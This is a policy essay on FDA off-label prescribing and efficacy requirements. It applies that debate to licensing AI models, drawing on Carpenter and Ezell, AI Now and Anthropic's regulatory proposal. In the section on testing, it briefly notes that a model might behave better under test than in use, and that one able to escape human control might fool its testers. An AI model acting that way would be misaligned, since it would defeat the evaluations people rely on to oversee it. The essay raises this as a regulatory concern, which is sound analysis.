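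Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, surveyed some 500 doctors online. Almost all of them opposed efficacy requirements for off-label uses, but most wanted to keep the requirement for new drugs. Klein and Tabarrok then asked them whether this was inconsistent and received hundreds of written comments. They ask whether many of the doctors simply preferred the rules they were used to. On their website, *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, they argue that medicine already has its own way of judging efficacy, through journals, conferences, colleagues and compendia, and that it could do the same for new drugs.

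The doctors may have answered as they did because they prefer the status quo, or because they believe the first set of trials is worth much more than the second. It's hard to distinguish these explanations with a survey in one country, so a better test would be to ask doctors who work under different rules. Tabarrok mentions that Israel banned off-label prescribing at the time, and he wondered whether Israeli doctors resented the ban. If they were happy with it, the case for status quo bias would be stronger.

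Doctors' support for the FDA may also rest partly on a mistaken idea of what it requires. Mulero (2019), in *Physicians’ Favorable Views of FDA Drug Approval Standards Underscore ‘Disconnect,’ Survey Finds*, reports on a survey of 686 physicians, many of whom had a view of the approval process that didn't match how it worked at the time.

### Three cases of harm

FDA officials blamed off-label prescribing for several medical disasters, and Tabarrok disputes that explanation in each case. One case involved encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1980s, doctors gave them to many patients who had extra beats after a heart attack, on the theory that fewer extra beats would mean fewer cardiac arrests. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening irregular rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms.

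In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a randomized trial by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that the drugs caused cardiac arrests. In the full results, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. About 800,000 people were taking these or closely related drugs when the first results came out.

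The FDA pointed to doctors who had prescribed the drugs off-label to patients without symptoms. Tabarrok answers that this was uncommon and that the drugs also caused excess deaths in approved uses. He concludes that it is risky to judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as extra heartbeats that stands in for the outcome patients care about. He is probably right that off-label prescribing played a small part, although CAST enrolled patients with mild symptoms or none, so its results apply less directly to the sickest patients. The efficacy requirement did not protect patients either, since both drugs had met it.

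But CAST also weakens Tabarrok's case for relying on clinical experience. Hundreds of thousands of people took these drugs, and their doctors did not notice the danger, because heart patients often die anyway. One analysis found no rise in national heart deaths. Tabarrok suggests that the older drugs these replaced may have been just as deadly. If so, doctors had missed the problem for even longer.

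Fen-phen combined two diet drugs, fenfluramine and phentermine, that the FDA had approved separately for short-term use. Doctors began prescribing them together widely in the 1990s because the combination spared patients the fatigue that fenfluramine often caused. In July 1997 the Mayo Clinic announced 24 cases of heart-valve disease in women on the combination, and fenfluramine left the market that September. Phentermine stayed on the market because the FDA had no confirmed cases in people who took it alone. Tabarrok concludes that the harm came from fenfluramine, a drug the FDA had approved in 1973, and adds that the agency could never test every combination doctors use.

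Both points are fair. But the off-label combination made fenfluramine so popular that off-label prescribing spread the harm, even if the larger number of patients also helped expose it. An efficacy trial of the combination might have missed the problem, since the trials behind fenfluramine's own approval did.

Calcium channel blockers, which treat chest pain, are a harder case for Tabarrok. William Schultz, an FDA deputy commissioner, told the Senate in 1996 that doctors widely prescribed them off-label to heart-attack survivors without symptoms, for whom they had no established benefit. Doctors generally should not combine them with beta blockers, so these patients went without beta blockers, which cut deaths by 25% to 30%. Schultz thought this probably caused thousands of deaths a year.

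Tabarrok accepts these claims for the sake of argument and blames the FDA's limits on advertising. If the makers of both kinds of drug could advertise, he argues, doctors would learn that beta blockers were better and switch. But the beta blockers timolol and propranolol were already approved for preventing second heart attacks, so their makers could already advertise that use. Lifting the limits would mainly have helped the makers of calcium channel blockers. If Schultz was right, many doctors were still choosing the worse drug fifteen years after timolol's approval. In the worked example above, a lag that long makes testing first worthwhile even if 70% of uses work.

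### Two Covid treatments

In the spring of 2020, doctors treated Covid patients off-label with hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, and with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. RECOVERY, a publicly funded British trial, randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care alone. Its results for both drugs came out in June, about three months after the trial began.

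| Drug | Patients | Died within 28 days on the drug | Died within 28 days on usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | All | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone | On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone | On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Dexamethasone | Not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Hydroxychloroquine did not help. Dexamethasone saved lives, but only among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The higher death rates among patients given hydroxychloroquine, and among patients given dexamethasone who were not on oxygen, could be due to chance. No doctor could have reliably detected a three-percentage-point difference in death rates among their own patients.

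The trial was not run to get a drug approved, and the FDA's own judgment helped little. The agency authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and revoked the authorization in June. The episode therefore strongly supports the need for randomized trials in medicine, but only weakly supports the need for a regulator with a veto. Tabarrok, who wants the FDA to support trials of off-patent drugs, could accept all of this.

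But someone has to pay for trials and get patients into them. Britain's chief medical officers had urged hospitals to enroll Covid patients in trials and discouraged unproven treatments outside them, so doctors there were under some pressure not to prescribe whatever they liked. RECOVERY was also unusually easy to run, because thousands of patients were arriving at once and it took only 28 days to see who survived. Trials in slower diseases can take years, and governments can't be counted on to fund them all. For most new drugs, companies run the trials because the FDA won't approve a drug without them. A defender of the efficacy requirement need only believe that doctors would have less evidence without it, not that FDA officials judge evidence better than doctors do.

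### Letting insurers decide

Insurers, rather than the FDA, might be able to make companies run trials. Simon's *Gatekeeping Drugs* (2025) considers a system in which the FDA would admit drugs to the market mainly on evidence of safety, and insurers would pay only for uses with evidence of efficacy. Something similar already exists for certain off-label uses. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for elderly and disabled people, uses its own criteria to decide which of these uses to cover and relies partly on outside experts to evaluate the evidence. Medicare accounted for more than 30% of US drug spending in 2021. Its coverage decisions influence most private insurers, and more than half the states have similar coverage rules for cancer drugs.

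Such a system could preserve much of the incentive to run trials. Simon puts the median list price of a new drug in 2023 at $300,000 a year. Few patients could pay that themselves, so insurers could come close to vetoing an expensive drug by refusing to cover it without proof of efficacy. They would have little control over cheap drugs, because patients could pay cash and a company could profit from a useless product without ever testing it.

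Doctors also find ways around payment rules. The 1991 General Accounting Office study that Tabarrok cites found that 62% of doctors had admitted patients to the hospital solely because insurers refused to cover off-label drugs for outpatients. Another 23% said the refusals had forced them to change their preferred treatment. Insurers can judge a use only if they know what the drug was prescribed for. In the French system that Tunçel studied, patients could fill a prescription without a specific diagnosis, and the insurer paid the same share whatever the drug was for.

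Simon uses the idea to test proposals for weakening drug approval and doesn't recommend a quick switch. The harms he lists include unequal access and disruption to drug development and liability rules, and he thinks any reform should be careful and controlled. He also calls the choice between safety and efficacy a false dichotomy. Because safety, as the FDA defines it, depends partly on a drug's benefits, even an agency that judged only safety would need some evidence that the drug works.

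## What the argument implies for licensing AI models

Opponents of AI licensing often cite the FDA, but usually for its delays rather than for off-label prescribing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after Hassett's remark in May 2026, retells the beta-blocker story and repeats the charge that nobody counts the patients who die waiting. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months", so even a fairly quick review could take up much of the time a model is in use. The essay also makes arguments that have little to do with drugs, such as that startups, unlike large companies, can't afford to comply, and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

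Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made a similar case in 2023, warning of "technological stagnation" if the government created an FDA for algorithms. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, predicts that a cautious agency would block models that give professional advice, for fear of upsetting occupational licensing boards.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) expects officials to neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe because most of the damage would fall outside any one country and after the next election. Meanwhile, he expects them to protect organized interests at home and build military AI. His main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists fought for and which now delays solar and wind farms. One reader replied that he would have to show that AI rules will resemble that law more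 than successes like the Clean Air Act. His prediction that officials will neglect the most important risks is also in tension with Alex Tabarrok's prediction that fear of blame for approving something harmful will make them too cautious.

Neither these writers nor Alex Tabarrok seems to use off-label prescribing as an argument against AI licensing. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *AI and the FDA* (2025) is about AI finding new uses for old drugs. An off-label argument against licensing is therefore a reconstruction, though an easy one.

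### The off-label argument applied to AI

Doctors find new uses for drugs faster than the FDA can confirm them, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than any drug. The same model can fix code, translate a medical record and tutor a child. No authority could run a trial of each use, but millions of users try things, drop what doesn't work and tell each other what does. If medicine can rely on this kind of trial and error with drugs, which can kill the people who take them, then people can surely rely on it with a tool that mostly produces text.

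Research on AI regulation supports the premise about uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because existing rules assume that a system has a well-defined task. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) compares a model to an expert who performs many different tasks. The FDA has already faced this problem. Its device rules suit software with a finite set of tasks, such as reading CT scans, and according to Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar*, the agency had yet to authorize any generative AI model.

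This is a convincing argument against making developers prove that a model works for each use, but hardly anyone proposes that.

### The case for review before release

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) comes closest to calling for an efficacy requirement. Every AI system carries some risk, so a regulator has to ask whether the benefits justify it, and AI Now thinks clear evidence of the benefits is lacking. Developers prefer red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, but red-teaming doesn't show that a product works. AI Now also agrees with Robertson that approval rules produce knowledge, and thinks they might do so for AI.

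But AI Now thinks this approach works best for finished applications, where someone can say what the product should do and check whether it does. For the general models these applications are built on, it suggests requiring documentation and perhaps borrowing rules from financial regulation. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. So even AI Now doesn't ask for the kind of rule that the off-label argument defeats.

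Advocates of safety review focus on the models themselves. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA to recommend closer oversight of the most capable ones. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, which is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. He says Anthropic at first backed only disclosure rules because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that the hacking abilities of Mythos have since made them concrete.

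The rules would cover Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected the essay to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its dominance. However, Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) would exempt small companies. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The proposal is also looser than a license in the strict sense, because developers would not need an agency's approval for each release, though the agency could punish violations and stop further releases.

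### One safety check, then free use

Amodei's four tests are about danger rather than usefulness, so they resemble the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 law that Alex Tabarrok wanted to repeal. Someone could accept everything Alex Tabarrok says about efficacy and still support a safety license for AI. Maxwell Tabarrok also distinguishes safety from efficacy in drug regulation. He would make the FDA's efficacy testing non-binding, and he says he could have argued against its safety testing as well but didn't. Amodei wants the FDA to speed up drug approvals, which is consistent with wanting a safety check on AI.

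Off-label drugs have all passed a safety review, so the closest equivalent for AI is one review of the model, after which people may use it for anything legal. Off-label prescribing is a better precedent for a narrow safety license than for no license. Someone who opposes any review before release needs evidence from a market without one, such as the drug market before 1938.

One weak spot in the comparison is the meaning of "safe". An AI regulator that borrowed the FDA's definition would need evidence of benefits, so it would still have to assess efficacy. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, points out that the knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, so a regulator can't avoid weighing benefits against harms. The 2026 essay against an FDA for AI also argues that any safety test should count the benefits lost to delay. Under Anthropic's proposal,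 a regulator would assess only whether a significant risk of catastrophe remains after safeguards. That test is simpler, but used alone it could block a model whose benefits justified the risk.

The other weak spot is that developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, whereas a pill stays the same from one use to the next. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask when a modified model counts as a new one. Reviewing every change would turn a single check into thousands, but if no change needed a new review, a developer could pass the first one and then make the model more dangerous.

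### Who catches the mistakes

Off-label prescribing relies on doctors, medical journals, insurers and courts to weed out bad uses. AI Now calls doctors and insurers a "second line of defense" when FDA review falls short, and finds little comparable in AI. Carpenter and Ezell likewise think the professional standards and liability rules for AI are still at an early stage.

For many uses this doesn't matter much. A programmer can see whether code runs, and professionals who use AI at work still answer to their own licensing boards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also refuse dangerous requests, whereas a drug company has no say over individual prescriptions. But the developer earns money when people use the model, so it has the same conflict of interest as a drug company promoting its own product.

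The gap is most serious when organizations use AI on other people. AI Now distinguishes the users of a system, such as employers or banks, from its subjects, who often don't know about it and can't opt out. If a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never find out, and the employer never sees how well that person would have done. Because learning from experience works badly here, there is good reason to demand proof that such a program works, but not to license the general model it was built on.

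### Harm to strangers

In an interview with AEI, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell observed that it is fairly obvious that the people a new medicine might harm are those who take it. That is partly why Alex Tabarrok trusts patients and their doctors to choose. But someone who uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon harms other people. Apart from special cases such as antibiotic resistance, off-label prescribing provides no evidence about how well free choice works when other people bear the harm.

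Withholding a model can also hurt people who don't use it. The 2026 essay notes that AI can find weaknesses in software, and it supports early access for people who defend computer systems. At least for hacking risks, limited release to defenders may therefore be better than a ban or a general release.

It also matters whether a release can be undone. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide three days after launching it, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal*. That is faster than a typical drug recall, and it makes releasing first and withdrawing later more practical for hosted models, provided the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it, so the case for review before release is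 much stronger.

Review at release can also come too late. Carpenter and Ezell observe that there is little risk of anyone stealing and using a failed drug, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can run it. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, which would go well beyond anything in drug law.

### Can tests find the danger?

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask whether AI meets them.

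| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A molecule | A model that many people can modify |
| Known companies | Makers have to come forward | A few large developers now, perhaps many later |
| Measurable risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | The FDA knows which trials are under way | Developers disclose little and inconsistently |
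| Control of unapproved products | Insurers and licensed providers help keep them out | Labs can move abroad, though large training runs are hard to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and measurement the biggest obstacles to licensing AI models. A drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks. Red-teaming covers only the dangers that testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than afterwards.

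Some of this has changed since 2024. Testers can now measure hacking ability fairly directly, by checking whether a model can break into a target system, and Mythos showed that the danger was real. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that could escape human control might also be able to fool its testers. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. A license based on poor tests would cause as much delay as one based on good tests, and might also create false confidence.

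Drug regulation developed over decades, as methods for running trials improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. But they acknowledge that the worst risks may require strict rules from the start, because it may be hard to recover from a catastrophe and apply the lesson.

### The worked example with an AI model

In the drug example, whether an efficacy rule was worthwhile depended on how many uses work. A safety review of AI models can be worthwhile even if nearly every model is useful and harmless.

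Suppose a new model provides 100 units of benefit a year beyond the model it replaces, and its successor arrives a year later. A review takes three months, uses resources worth 5 units, and has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. One model in 1,000 is dangerous, and releasing it would do 100,000 units of harm to other people. The review then prevents an expected 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 50 units of harm, while the delay loses 25 units of benefit and the testing uses 5.

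| Length of review | Chance the model is dangerous | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Review cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 5 | +37 |
| 3 months | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| 3 months | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 25 | 5 | −25 |
| 9 months | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 75 | 5 | −30 |
| 9 months | None | 0 | 75 | 5 | −80 |

In the last row, a harmless model is held back for most of its useful life, which is the case that opponents of licensing worry about. If a three-month review also wrongly blocked a quarter of the safe models, these false alarms would lose about 19 more units per model, nearly all of the gain in the second row.

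Developers may lose more from delay than these figures suggest. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. Users, however, still have the previous model while they wait.

Any such calculation is weak because nobody knows how likely or how large a catastrophe would be. Changing those two guesses can make almost any review look essential or pointless. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the most restrictive rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

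In replies to Maxwell Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo applied this calculation to a one-year pause in AI development. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a pause would help people alive today only if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed with Barnett on that threshold for people who mainly care about those now living. He guessed that a well-timed pause would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10% and doubted that a pause would reduce it in the ways people had suggested.

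### Regulating uses or developers instead

Governments could also regulate what people do with AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) favors rules for high-risk applications, partly because controls on models could concentrate power. States regulate doctors in a similar way. This approach suits hospitals and employers, which a regulator can identify and fine, but it does little to stop someone who is already planning a crime.

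Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. These rules can cover problems that a check at release misses, such as theft of a model or its risky use inside the company. They also avoid the question of when an updated model counts as new. Anthropic's proposal partly takes this approach. Under it, developers would have to maintain a security program, publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in outside evaluators. The regulator could stop further releases if a developer broke the rules, though in one version it would have to go to court first.

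Because of the events of mid-2026, some opponents of licensing began to worry that the government would block models without any law setting out how. The Cato Institute thinks an established approval process at least has to rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Under a system created by Congress, officials would also have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. But when the government restricted Anthropic's models, it relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a follow-up to the essay against an FDA for AI, compares this to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk.

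Cato and the follow-up essay both call for Congress to write clear rules. Anthropic does too. After the shutdown, it said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law (Fortune, 2026). The follow-up essay still opposes requiring a license before release, and it says Anthropic will probably use the episode to get that requirement.
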